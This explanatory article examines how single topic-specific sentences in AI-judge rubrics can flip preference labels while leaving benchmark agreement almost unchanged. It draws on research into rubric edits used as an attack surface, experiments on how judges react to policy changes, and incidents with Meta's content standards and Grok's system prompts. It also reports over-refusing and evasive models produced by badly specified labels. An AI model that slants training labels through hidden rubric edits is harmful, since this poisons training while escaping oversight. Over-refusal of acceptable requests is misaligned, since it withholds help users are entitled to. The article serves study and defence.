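# How Narrow Topic-Specific Clauses in Judge Rubrics Can Bias AI Feedback Labels

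## How does a sentence in a rubric become a training label?

Companies train chat assistants partly on comparisons. The assistant writes two responses to the same prompt, an evaluator records which one is better, and training makes responses like the better one more likely. Each recorded verdict is called a label. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, the evaluators are paid people. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a second language model, the judge, compares the responses using written instructions called a rubric.

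A rubric is ordinary prose, so changing what the labels reward can be as easy as adding a sentence. A request for concise answers applies to every prompt, but a topic-specific clause applies only to one subject, such as medicine or tax. It can shift the labels on that subject while leaving nearly all other labels unchanged. Developers usually check a judge by how often it matches human labels overall, and a shift on one small subject may barely change that figure.

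### From prompt to label

The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Anthropic researchers kept human labels for helpfulness (135,296 comparisons) but had a model label harmlessness (182,831 comparisons). The model acting as judge received a conversation, one written principle for picking the less harmful response, and two responses marked (A) and (B). The researchers took the probabilities the model assigned to writing (A) or (B) next, scaled them to add up to one, and used them as the label. They drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, so a badly worded principle would have affected about one label in sixteen. If a judge gets the same full rubric every time, a badly worded sentence is in the prompt for every label.

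*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes how a judge's prompt produces a label. The prompt starts with a preamble of instructions, which contains the rubric, followed by a few optional worked examples, the text and two candidate responses, and a short ending such as "Preferred Response=". The judge's next token should be "1" or "2", and the probabilities of those two tokens make a soft label, such as 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. Judges, especially small ones, tend to favour a response for its position in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the order reversed and averaged the results. Averaging helps against position bias but doesn't remove the effect of a slanted sentence in the preamble, because that sentence is there in both runs.

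Preference training comes next. In the main setup of Lee and colleagues the labels train a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score $r$. If the judge gave the first response probability $p$, the loss for that pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)-(1-p)\log\sigma(r_2-r_1),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_1-r_2)=p$, that is, when the gap between the scores reproduces the judge's own probability. The assistant then writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards high scores.

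Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the assistant on the labelled pairs themselves. For a winning response $y^+$ and a losing response $y^-$ to a prompt $x$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big]\Big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the assistant in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ sets how closely the assistant must stay to that copy. Reversing a label swaps $y^+$ and $y^-$. At the start of training, when the two models are identical, the reversed label produces exactly the opposite update from the original.

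Lee and colleagues also tried a version with no stored labels. The judge rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, is the reward. In all of these arrangements, the judge's verdicts are used to train the assistant, but the rubric itself is not in the assistant's training data.

Developers accept this for economic reasons. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation. They also trained one summariser on labels from a judge in Google's PaLM 2 family and another on human labels, then compared each with a baseline fine-tuned on example summaries but not on preferences. Human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback summariser to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-feedback one 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided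 Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production models whose technical reports describe rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, though often with only partial documentation.

### Labels and agreement in symbols

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, write a label as a function:

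$$\ell = J_\theta(x, y_1, y_2 \mid R).$$

The judge $J$, with fixed weights $\theta$, takes a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ and compares the responses using the rubric $R$. It returns either $y_1 \succ y_2$ (the first is better) or $y_2 \succ y_1$. The seed rubric $R$ is the rubric before an edit, and $R'$ is the rubric after it. A flip is a pair of responses on which the verdicts under $R$ and $R'$ differ.

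To find out whether a rubric works, developers run the judge on a benchmark $D$, a set of pairs that already carry trusted verdicts, the reference labels. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge matches them:

$$\mathrm{Agr}(R; D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_1,y_2)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[J_\theta(x,y_1,y_2\mid R)=\mathrm{Ref}(x,y_1,y_2)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues use the same measure but round soft labels first, so 0.6 against 0.4 becomes 1 against 0. Because of this rounding, agreement stays the same if an edit moves the judge's soft label for a pair from 0.95 to 0.55, even though the score gap that the reward model should learn drops from about 2.9 to 0.2.

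Judges also often disagree with reference labels when the rubric hasn't been altered. Ding and colleagues tested the open-weight model Qwen3-14B with a standard helpfulness rubric, and it matched the reference labels on 72.8% of pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Because the judge already disagrees with the reference on more than a quarter of pairs, a few extra flipped labels would be hard to notice.

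*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human would prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with the probability that a model would. It then raises two issues: how well the model's preferences match human judgment, and how the model's bias affects what the trained model learns. The rate of agreement between the model and humans measures only the first, and only as an average over the examples in the benchmark.

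### A clause for medicine doses

A topic-specific clause has two parts, a condition that selects some content and an instruction that applies only there. Take a rubric for general helpfulness like the one Ding and colleagues started from, which they borrowed from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge has to choose the response that best follows the user's instructions and answers the question, with accuracy, depth and level of detail among the factors. Now somebody adds a sentence:

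> For questions about medicine doses, prefer the response that refers the user to a professional.

The first half is the condition and the second half is the instruction.

Suppose a user asks how many paracetamol tablets an adult can take in a day. Response A gives the standard limits, as in the NHS's *About paracetamol for adults*: one or two 500mg tablets at a time, at least four hours between doses, no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. It ends with a reminder to check the packet, since some people, such as those under 50kg, may need less. Response B is a single line of advice to ask a pharmacist. Under the seed rubric A should win, because A answers the question and B doesn't. With the new sentence in place, a judge that obeys it picks B:

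$$J_\theta(x_{\text{dose}},A,B\mid R)=A\succ B,\qquad J_\theta(x_{\text{dose}},A,B\mid R')=B\succ A.$$

Suppose instead that the prompt asks how long to boil an egg, and one response gives the minutes while the other suggests looking in a cookbook. The clause's condition is false and the rest of the rubric is unchanged, so the response with the minutes wins with or without the clause. If the judge repeats this pattern over thousands of prompts, the result is targeted label bias, in which labels on one kind of content move consistently in one direction and the others stay roughly where they were.

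The clause can only separate two responses when one refers the user to a professional and the other doesn't. The NHS page gives the figures and also tells readers who are unsure to speak to a pharmacist or doctor. If Response A had done the same, both responses would satisfy the clause, the label would depend on the older criteria, and A would probably win again. So the number of labels the clause flips depends partly on what the assistant tends to write.

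The label also depends on which cases the judge counts as meeting the clause's condition. A clause about medicine doses, for example, might or might not cover a question about vitamin D or a painkiller for a dog. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that training pipelines of the Constitutional AI type have no explicit check on whether a rule applies to a given case. The judge decides this while producing its verdict, and leaves no record of how it decided unless it also writes out its reasoning.

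A change in general criteria works differently. Shan and Shao write a rubric-based score as a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\, s(c_k,x,y),$$

where $s$ is the score of response $y$ on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. A general edit changes some $w_k$ for all prompts. One rubric in the experiments of Ding and colleagues acquired a criterion that favours directness and penalises extra context, and it flipped a verdict about how a startup founder might introduce themselves at a party. Nothing in that criterion mentions parties or startups, and it would bear on eggs and paracetamol alike. The dose clause amounts to a criterion whose weight is zero for almost every prompt and large for a few. A description of the judge with one fixed set of weights has no room for that. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of how judges prioritise different qualities in a response, uses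 a linear model of this sort for simplicity and names weights that depend on context as a next step.

The condition in the dose clause is a topic stated in plain English, so a user can set it off by asking about a headache, and any reviewer who opens the file can read it. This also distinguishes the clause from a hidden trigger word attack, in which somebody teaches a model to change its behaviour when a particular string appears, typically one that means nothing to an outsider.

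Ding and colleagues study an editor who can change only the rubric $R$, while $x$, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $\theta$ stay fixed. This differs from tampering with the responses or the judge's weights. A security team that compared the model file and the response data before and after the edit would find no difference.

### Who adds the sentence, and why

Many people can help shape a rubric. At first it was a few researchers, and *Constitutional AI* describes its 16 principles as an ad hoc selection for research purposes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a much wider process for the company's public statement of how its models should behave. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The Model Spec isn't itself a judge rubric, but its history suggests how many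 people can contribute to such a document. Contractors who run a labelling operation also work with the rubric. Sometimes the public contributes too. In an exercise described by He and colleagues, about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements for a constitution, and the organisers reworded those with enough support into instructions for choosing between responses.

Software also edits rubrics. An automated prompt optimiser runs the judge on sample pairs, shows a language model where the verdicts were wrong, and has it rewrite the instructions. Ding and colleagues used such a loop to look for what they call rubric-induced preference drift, in which an edit maintains agreement on the benchmark but lowers it on some target domain. The rewriting model was given no indication that some of the "errors" it was correcting were right answers. Its edits did damage because the researchers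 had chosen examples to cause it.

The dose clause could have been written by someone who wants the assistant to be useless on medicines, or just as easily by someone careless. Carelessness has had comparable results before. *Constitutional AI* reports that Anthropic had earlier asked crowdworkers simply to choose the more harmless response, and that this probably generated a lot of data favouring evasive answers. Nobody had set out to train an evasive assistant, but a canned refusal is harmless, so the workers who picked it were following their instructions.

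The clause could also be sincere policy. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a model answering questions on sensitive subjects, including medical, legal and financial ones, should give the user information, leave definitive advice to licensed professionals, and add a short disclaimer or a recommendation to seek qualified help. The worked examples show that this rule is subtler than the dose clause. If a user gets dizzy on standing up, the approved reply explains the likely cause and then says when to see a doctor, while a bare diagnosis counts as a violation. If a user asks about buying a stock, a reply that does little more than disclaim expertise is also a violation. This policy would probably favour Response A in the paracetamol pair. But someone who had to fit it into one line of a rubric might well write the dose clause, which favours the other response.

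By contrast, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person, may come to care more about covering itself than about the user. It also criticises "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". Yet Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* says that the company may issue supplementary guidelines on specific issues, such as medical advice, and wants its models to put these ahead of more general helpfulness. A special rule about medicine is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing.

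Agreement doesn't settle the question of intent either, because the reference labels also reflect someone's policy. The dose clause would raise agreement on dose questions if the annotators had been told to favour referral, and lower it if they had been told to favour direct answers. *JudgeProfile* notes more generally that a judge's better perception of the qualities in a response does not determine whose standards it should apply. Courts interpreting an ambiguous statute can consult committee reports and debates for what the drafters meant, though lawyers argue about how much weight these deserve. He et al. find no counterpart to these records in the way developers write constitutions for AI, so a reviewer who reads the dose clause a year later may have only the sentence itself as evidence of what it was meant to do.

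## What do real topic-specific clauses look like, and have bad ones passed review?

Rules that apply to only one subject are normal in AI training, and OpenAI built a method out of them. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain that vague instructions had led some human annotators to favour replies that gave a US suicide hotline number when users mentioned self-harm. That number doesn't help somebody in another country. General principles for AI judges, such as choosing the less harmful response, also leave the judge to decide what counts as harmful. So the researchers wrote separate rules for different subjects.

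### OpenAI's rules for each subject

The example policy in Mu and colleagues' experiments covers four content areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Each area is split into categories, each with a prescribed type of response. A hard refusal contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal declines with more care for the user's situation. For some categories, the model should comply. These include borderline requests, such as classifying a hateful text or summarising a historical event. The researchers included these requests so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse whenever a sensitive word came up.

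Under the self-harm policy, the model should comply with requests to discuss suicide rates or write a story in which a character dies by suicide. If a user expresses a wish to die or asks for a method, the model should give a soft refusal. A second model, the grader, then checks the reply against a list of short yes-or-no statements. A good soft refusal acknowledges the user's emotional state, gently encourages them to seek help and suggests a professional. It doesn't criticise or insult them, and it preferably avoids listing specific resources, which deals with the hotline problem.

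The grader's answers go straight into the reward:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=r(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Here $r$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Most of the $\phi_i$ are the grader's probabilities that particular statements are true of reply $y$, and the rest are probabilities that the reply falls into one of five overall classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ on synthetic replies whose correct ranking they already knew, aiming for each better reply to score at least 1 higher than each worse one. They also tried hand-set weights of 1 for an ideal reply, −1/3 for an unacceptable one and −1 for one with disallowed content. If the grader is certain of its answers, these weights add 1 to the score of a kind reply that meets every requirement, subtract 1/3 from that of a reply that scolds the user, and subtract 1 from that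 of a reply that supplies a method. The rules therefore add 4/3 to the gap between the kind reply and the scolding one.

The policy treats the same behaviour differently on different subjects. It requires a suggestion to seek professional help in a soft refusal but marks down a hard refusal that includes one. The dose clause is therefore not unusual in rewarding referral on only one subject.

Each prompt still has to be matched to a rule. Mu and colleagues did this automatically before grading and compared the results with human labels. People agreed with 96% of the automatic "soft refusal" labels, 90% of the "hard refusal" labels and 85% of the "comply" labels. So a person would have put about one in seven of the "comply" prompts under a different rule.

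The method worked well. In a human evaluation, the model trained with these rules avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and avoided refusing acceptable requests 97.0% of the time. A model trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. Leaving a specific rule out of the instructions can evidently do a lot of damage too. An earlier version of the second model refused every acceptable request in the evaluation set because the researchers had asked annotators for varied responses but hadn't said how many of the acceptable requests should come with an example of a bad refusal. Only a third did. The safety data was just 1% of the reward model's training data, and the researchers noticed the problem only after training.

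### Rules chosen for each pair

A rule can also end up applying to only some content without having a condition in its text. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules, cut these to the 100 that overlapped least, and used only five for each pair of responses. They chose the five with the highest values of

$$|\psi_i(x,y_A)-\psi_i(x,y_B)|+\gamma\,\mathrm{sim}(x,u_i).$$

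The first term is the difference between the two responses' scores on rule $u_i$. The second measures how close the rule is in meaning to the prompt, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. For a prompt about putting out a fire at work, the second term would be low for a rule about sexual harassment. A judge then rated both responses on the five chosen rules, and the response with the higher average was labeled as preferred. Scoring every pair on all 100 rules takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a small model to predict which five to use.

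They trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs labelled this way and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. It scored 95.1, up from 92.7 before the extra training. Labels from five randomly chosen rules gave 93.3, and labels from all 100 rules gave 93.9. But the gain was uneven. The score rose from 77.2 to 91.2 on questions that a model should decline, but fell from 96.4 to 93.2 on harmless questions containing alarming words, even though nobody had set out to slant a rule.

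Selecting rules this way would also make a bad rule harder to assess. A reviewer could read all 100 rules and still not know which prompts each one would apply to. And because the formula favours rules on which the two responses differ, it would tend to pick a slanted rule for the pairs that rule could affect most.

### Rules by subject in published specifications

Public specifications for current models also contain topic-specific rules. OpenAI's Model Spec has one for medical, legal and financial questions, as described earlier. In July 2025 The Decoder published instructions from a revised system prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot. One applied to controversial queries that needed a search, and another to subjective political questions worded to force a partisan answer.

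In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a model to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into a rubric of 329 separately scored items in 50 subsections. They wanted every item to be precise enough for a judge to know when it didn't apply, so that a plain factual answer wouldn't lose marks for lacking critical feedback nobody had asked for. For their experiments they kept only 89 items, mostly those on which the candidate responses differed meaningfully. Many of the other 240 concerned behaviour that rarely or never came up. A reviewer who flagged every rule that has no effect on most prompts would flag most of this rubric.

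### Five forms a clause can take

A clause can change a verdict in several ways. The examples below are deliberately harmless, and a developer could have a good reason for any of them.

| Form | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weight | For travel itineraries, count cost twice as heavily as any other factor. | How much a criterion matters |
| Tie-breaker | If two film recommendations are equally good, prefer the older film. | The verdict on close pairs |
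| Redefined term | In recipes, "complete" means that every quantity is in grams. | What satisfies a criterion |
| Shifted burden of proof | In gardening answers, treat a planting date as wrong unless the response names the climate. | What the judge assumes without evidence |
| Exception | Prefer shorter responses, except when explaining the rules of a board game. | Where a general rule stops |

The effect of changing a weight depends on how close the responses' original scores were. Suppose itinerary A beats itinerary B by 0.3 overall, but B is 0.2 better on cost. Adding 1 to the weight on cost gives B another 0.2, and A still wins. Adding 2 instead gives B 0.4, and the label flips. Gaebler and colleagues deliberately changed weights, raising the reward for conservative argument and lowering the reward for liberal argument by the same amount. All three models they trained shifted towards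 conservative positions.

A tie-breaker is weaker, since it only matters when the judge is otherwise undecided. If the dose clause had been a tie-breaker, it would not have affected the paracetamol pair, because Response A is plainly better. Its effect could still add up on a subject where the assistant often writes two equally good responses, because it would decide all those close calls the same way. It would also be hard to call any one of those decisions a mistake.

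Redefining a term in a rubric changes which responses score well without changing the weights. OpenAI's rules do this openly, defining an "ideal" reply to a request for criminal advice very differently from an "ideal" reply to a person in distress. In the recipe example, a response that uses cups and spoons could lose points for completeness even though it leaves nothing out.

In July 2025, xAI added a system prompt instruction telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). This instruction shifts the burden of proof without naming a correct answer, because it determines which side loses when neither has given evidence. In a judge rubric, a clause like this would matter most for responses that make unsupported claims.

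An exception turns off a general rule for some content, so the judge scores that content on the remaining criteria. Whether this does harm depends on what those criteria reward. The board-game exception will probably produce long explanations if the rubric also favours detail, but it may change very little if nothing else in the rubric rewards length.

### Meta's content standards

Some bad topic-specific instructions have been used in practice. The cases below involve Meta's content standards and Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives along with users' messages. None involves a judge rubric, but they can still help show how a bad instruction gets into a document and who notices it.

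The clearest case of a bad clause with formal approval comes from Meta. In August 2025 Reuters described an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in a report that Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. The 200-plus-page document set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviour when building and training Meta's AI products. One clause made it acceptable to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", although a nearby clause made it unacceptable to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

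Other rules in the standards were ordinary. One barred the chatbot from giving definitive legal, healthcare or financial advice with phrases such as "I recommend". Another banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics, which allowed the chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. This clause has the same form as the board-game example.

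Reuters exposed the problem when it obtained the document and asked Meta about it. Meta then removed the passages that allowed romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He also said Meta hadn't revised other passages that Reuters had flagged. In a letter, Senator Markey cited the reported approvals and called it inexplicable that the clause had got in by error.

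It's hard for outsiders to tell how far this was an error and how far it reflected a decision. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports on internal documents filed in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. According to those documents, safety staff had warned that Meta's AI companions were capable of sexual interactions, and Mark Zuckerberg approved access for minors. His decision concerned who could use the chatbots, so it doesn't explain how the clause came to be written, but the warnings suggest that some staff were aware of a closely related risk.

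Meta's later guidelines for contractors, obtained by Business Insider, replaced a bad topic-specific clause with more careful ones. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, they bar romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one. The chatbots may still discuss subjects such as abuse, provided the conversation doesn't enable or encourage it.

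The standards defined what was acceptable, which they said wasn't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", but a judge has to pick a winner. If a judge had used the romance clause, it wouldn't have marked down the replies the clause allowed. The clause alone wouldn't have made the judge prefer those replies, but a criterion that favoured engaging or affectionate replies could then have put them first.

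### Grok's system prompts

In February 2025 an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought it would help and hadn't asked anyone for confirmation. Users could read Grok's prompt, and xAI removed the instruction after several found it and posted about it. Babuschkin said the system was working as it should. That is fair as far as public prompts go, but it was users, not an internal check, who caught the instruction.

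Another unauthorised change followed at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", but didn't give its wording. Someone had bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes, and Neowin (2025) reported that the company didn't disclose who. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists xAI's planned remedies: publishing its system prompts on GitHub, adding checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and setting up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

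The May instruction was easy to notice partly because it affected Grok's replies on unrelated subjects. If Grok had raised the claims only when somebody asked about South African politics, far fewer users would have seen them. A clause in a judge rubric would be even harder to notice, because it directly affects labels in a training set rather than public posts.

On the night of 7 July 2025, an update to the code behind Grok on X restored instructions that xAI had retired. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove parts of a system and see what changes. It blamed three lines in the instructions. The first described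 Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", the second was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third was an instruction to reply like a human and be engaging.

Only the line about political correctness comes close to naming a topic. The other two are general style advice that would be harmless in a reply to a post about football, but xAI says they led Grok to echo the extremism in extremist posts. Reviewers who only look for conditions that mention a topic can miss a rule that causes harm on one kind of content. The new checks on prompt edits introduced in May also didn't stop this, perhaps because the old lines returned through a code change.

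xAI removed the retired code and published the new system prompt. It didn't abandon all of that month's instructions, however. A permission to make politically incorrect claims if they were well supported disappeared from the prompt for Grok 3, but The Decoder found a version of it in the prompt for Grok 4, along with the warning about biased media.

The xAI instructions most like a judge's rubric were those for its human trainers. BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, a reprint of a Business Insider story, describes a project xAI called "political neutrality". Workers wrote challenging questions on subjects such as feminism, socialism and gender identity, then adjusted Grok's responses. xAI told them to watch for creeping political correctness, including terms like "LGBTQ+" when the user hadn't brought them up. Such guidance shapes the model's training, unlike a line in a system prompt,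 so deleting the guidance later wouldn't undo what the model had learned.

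## Do judges obey a narrow clause?

A topic-specific clause can bias labels only if the judge identifies a prompt as meeting the clause's condition and then gives the clause more weight than the general criteria. With the dose clause, the judge would have to classify a question about paracetamol tablets as a question about medicine doses, then prefer the one-line referral even though the rest of the rubric rewards accurate, detailed answers. The evidence on whether judges would do this is mixed. Several commercial models readily changed their verdicts when researchers changed the policy, but a small open-weight model usually gave the same verdict on a criterion and on its reverse.

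### Which instruction wins

Lawyers resolve conflicts like this one with the rule that a specific provision prevails over a general one. If one line of a lease bans pets and another allows one cat, the tenant can keep a cat. Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner include the rule in *Reading Law*, their handbook on interpreting legal texts. Under this rule, the dose clause overrides the general criteria, so a judge that picks the referral is applying the rubric correctly.

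But other rules in the same handbook could lead a judge to pick Response A. One is to interpret provisions so that they are compatible. A judge following it could decide that the clause only ranks responses that already answer the question. Another is to favour the reading that serves the document's purpose. If the judge assumed that the clause was there to stop the assistant from inventing doses, it might still pick A, whose figures are correct. The dose clause doesn't specify which approach to take.

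He and colleagues turned 12 such approaches into short instructions for judges. Their version of the specific-over-general rule tells the judge to treat a specific instruction as a refinement of the general one, or an exception to it. They reworded 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and asked five open-weight models whether the assistant's replies in real conversations complied with them. The main experiment used 5,000 conversations and the five rules on which the models disagreed most. The measure of disagreement was entropy. If a share $p$ of the judges say that a reply complies, the entropy is

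$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when one dissents and 0.97 when they split three to two.

With no instruction on how to read the rules, average entropy ranged from 0.56 to 0.81. The specific-over-general instruction lowered it by between 0.03 and 0.13 for all five rules, but for each rule, another instruction lowered it more. For a rule requiring caution and conservative judgment, for example, the instruction to read provisions as compatible cut entropy from 0.56 to 0.42, while specific-over-general cut it to 0.53. Each prompt contained just one rule, so no judge had to choose between a general rule and a conflicting specific one. The experiment is evidence that judges respond to advice on interpretation, but it didn't test whether they put specific clauses first without being told to.

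The judges disagreed most about a rule with no stated condition, which required every reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". At least one of the five judges dissented on 94% of the conversations tested, probably because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. One judge could fail a pancake recipe for not mentioning equality, while another could pass it for not denying equality. He and colleagues also had a model revise a rule requiring replies to oppose torture and slavery so that it only forbade promoting or condoning them. The revision reduced average entropy from 0.265 to 0.027 when a single judge applied the rule under all 12 instructions. The dose clause names its own subject, so judges should find it easier to tell when it applies.

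Judges may still apply a narrow clause too widely. To find each model's default reading, the researchers took cases where it gave opposite verdicts under a narrow, literal instruction and a broad, purpose-based one, then checked which of the two its ordinary verdict matched. All five models leaned towards the broad reading overall, though this varied by rule. A judge with this habit might extend the dose clause to vitamin D or to a painkiller for a dog. That would bias more labels, but it would also spread the bias beyond the subject the clause names.

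### Rewording a policy and changing it

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether judges can distinguish a change of wording from a change of meaning. Each judge received a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, and returned a verdict of safe or unsafe. The policy listed six kinds of violation, such as facilitating fraud or sharing user data without authorisation. The records came from ASSEBench and R-Judge, two public benchmarks with human labels. GPT-5.4-mini evaluated 500 records, and the other judges evaluated subsets of 200 to 300.

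The test of wording alone used a model's rewrites of the policy, which restructured its sentences, swapped in synonyms or moved its exceptions to the front. A rewrite entered the main analysis only if all three annotators agreed that it preserved the meaning on six points.

Even with an unchanged prompt, a judge doesn't always repeat itself. The researchers therefore ran each original prompt three times at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's output most repeatable, and compared the verdicts in pairs. The share of pairs that differed is the jitter. They then measured the effect of a rewrite $T$ as

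$$\Delta_{\text{flip}}(T)=P_{\text{flip}}(T)-P_{\text{jitter}},$$

where $P_{\text{flip}}(T)$ is the share of verdicts that changed after the rewrite. This correction matters a great deal for some judges. GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts under equivalent rewrites, which looks like sensitivity to wording, but it also disagreed with itself 6.8% of the time when nothing had changed. The remaining 1.1% was not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a jitter of only 0.7%, so nearly all of its flips came from the rewrites.

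To test the effect of changing a policy's meaning, Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient version covering the same six kinds of violation. Under the strict version, sharing any user data with a third party was unsafe unless the user had explicitly authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, it was unsafe only if the agent had clear evidence that the user hadn't authorised the recipient, or if sharing caused significant harm. They also told the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict version, and to lean towards "safe" under the lenient one.

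The table gives the results for four inexpensive judges and one frontier model, GPT-5.6-sol. The two middle columns show flips above jitter. A negative figure means that the judge's verdict changed less often after a rewrite than on plain reruns.

| Judge | Jitter | All equivalent rewrites | Moved exceptions only | Strict to lenient (raw flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
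| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The policy clearly affected the judges' labels. Of the 516 flips in the last column, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as expected under a more lenient policy. These are raw figures, but jitter of 6.8% or less can't explain flip rates of 32% and above, and random changes would presumably have gone in both directions.

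In Weng and colleagues' results, judges reacted much more strongly to changes in a policy's meaning than to changes in its wording. For the four smaller judges, the lenient policy flipped at least three times as many verdicts as the most disruptive equivalent rewrite, and for GPT-5.4-mini about twenty times as many. These results don't really support the paper's conclusion that today's judges react to both kinds of change with comparable strength, though sensitivity to wording is a real flaw in some of these judges.

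The judges may follow a policy further than people would. ASSEBench has two human labels for each record, one from a strict labelling protocol and one from a lenient one. Even where these labels agreed, the smaller judges flipped between 30% and 68% of their verdicts when the policy became lenient. The comparison is rough because the human annotators weren't working from the same text as the judges. Still, a change in the rubric might change the verdict even in a case that looks clear-cut to people, such as the paracetamol pair, where almost anyone would pick Response A.

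Whether judges follow an edit seems to depend heavily on how explicit it is. Replacing "must not" with "should avoid" alone changed the smaller judges' flip rates by −2.5 to 6.1 percentage points relative to jitter. The full lenient policy also redefined each violation and included an instruction on which way to lean. The dose clause is similarly explicit because it specifies which response to prefer. A clause that only softened a verb might have very little effect.

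GPT-5.6-sol, the frontier judge, did best. No type of equivalent rewrite flipped its verdicts more often than plain reruns did, while the lenient policy flipped 59% of them, all in the expected direction. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its flips under equivalent rewrites were on clear cases. But that is a share of raw flips, which could all come from the same random variation seen in plain reruns.

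### Misread exceptions

For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, moving the exceptions flipped more verdicts than any other equivalent rewrite. In the researchers' example, the original sentence forbids an agent from sharing private information without verified authorisation. The rewrite allows and forbids the same things, but it first says that sharing is acceptable once the agent has verified authorisation, and then that sharing without it is a violation.

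One of DeepSeek's errors involved an agent that had republished material from a public health website. Both human labels were "safe", and DeepSeek agreed in all three runs with the original policy. DeepSeek called it unsafe when the exception was at the front of the policy, on the grounds that the agent had broken the rule against sharing private or confidential information without authorisation. The rule didn't apply, because the material was already public. A version of the policy with synonyms also flipped the verdict. DeepSeek had obeyed the rule but misjudged what it covered, and a prominent dose clause could likewise affect verdicts on neighbouring subjects.

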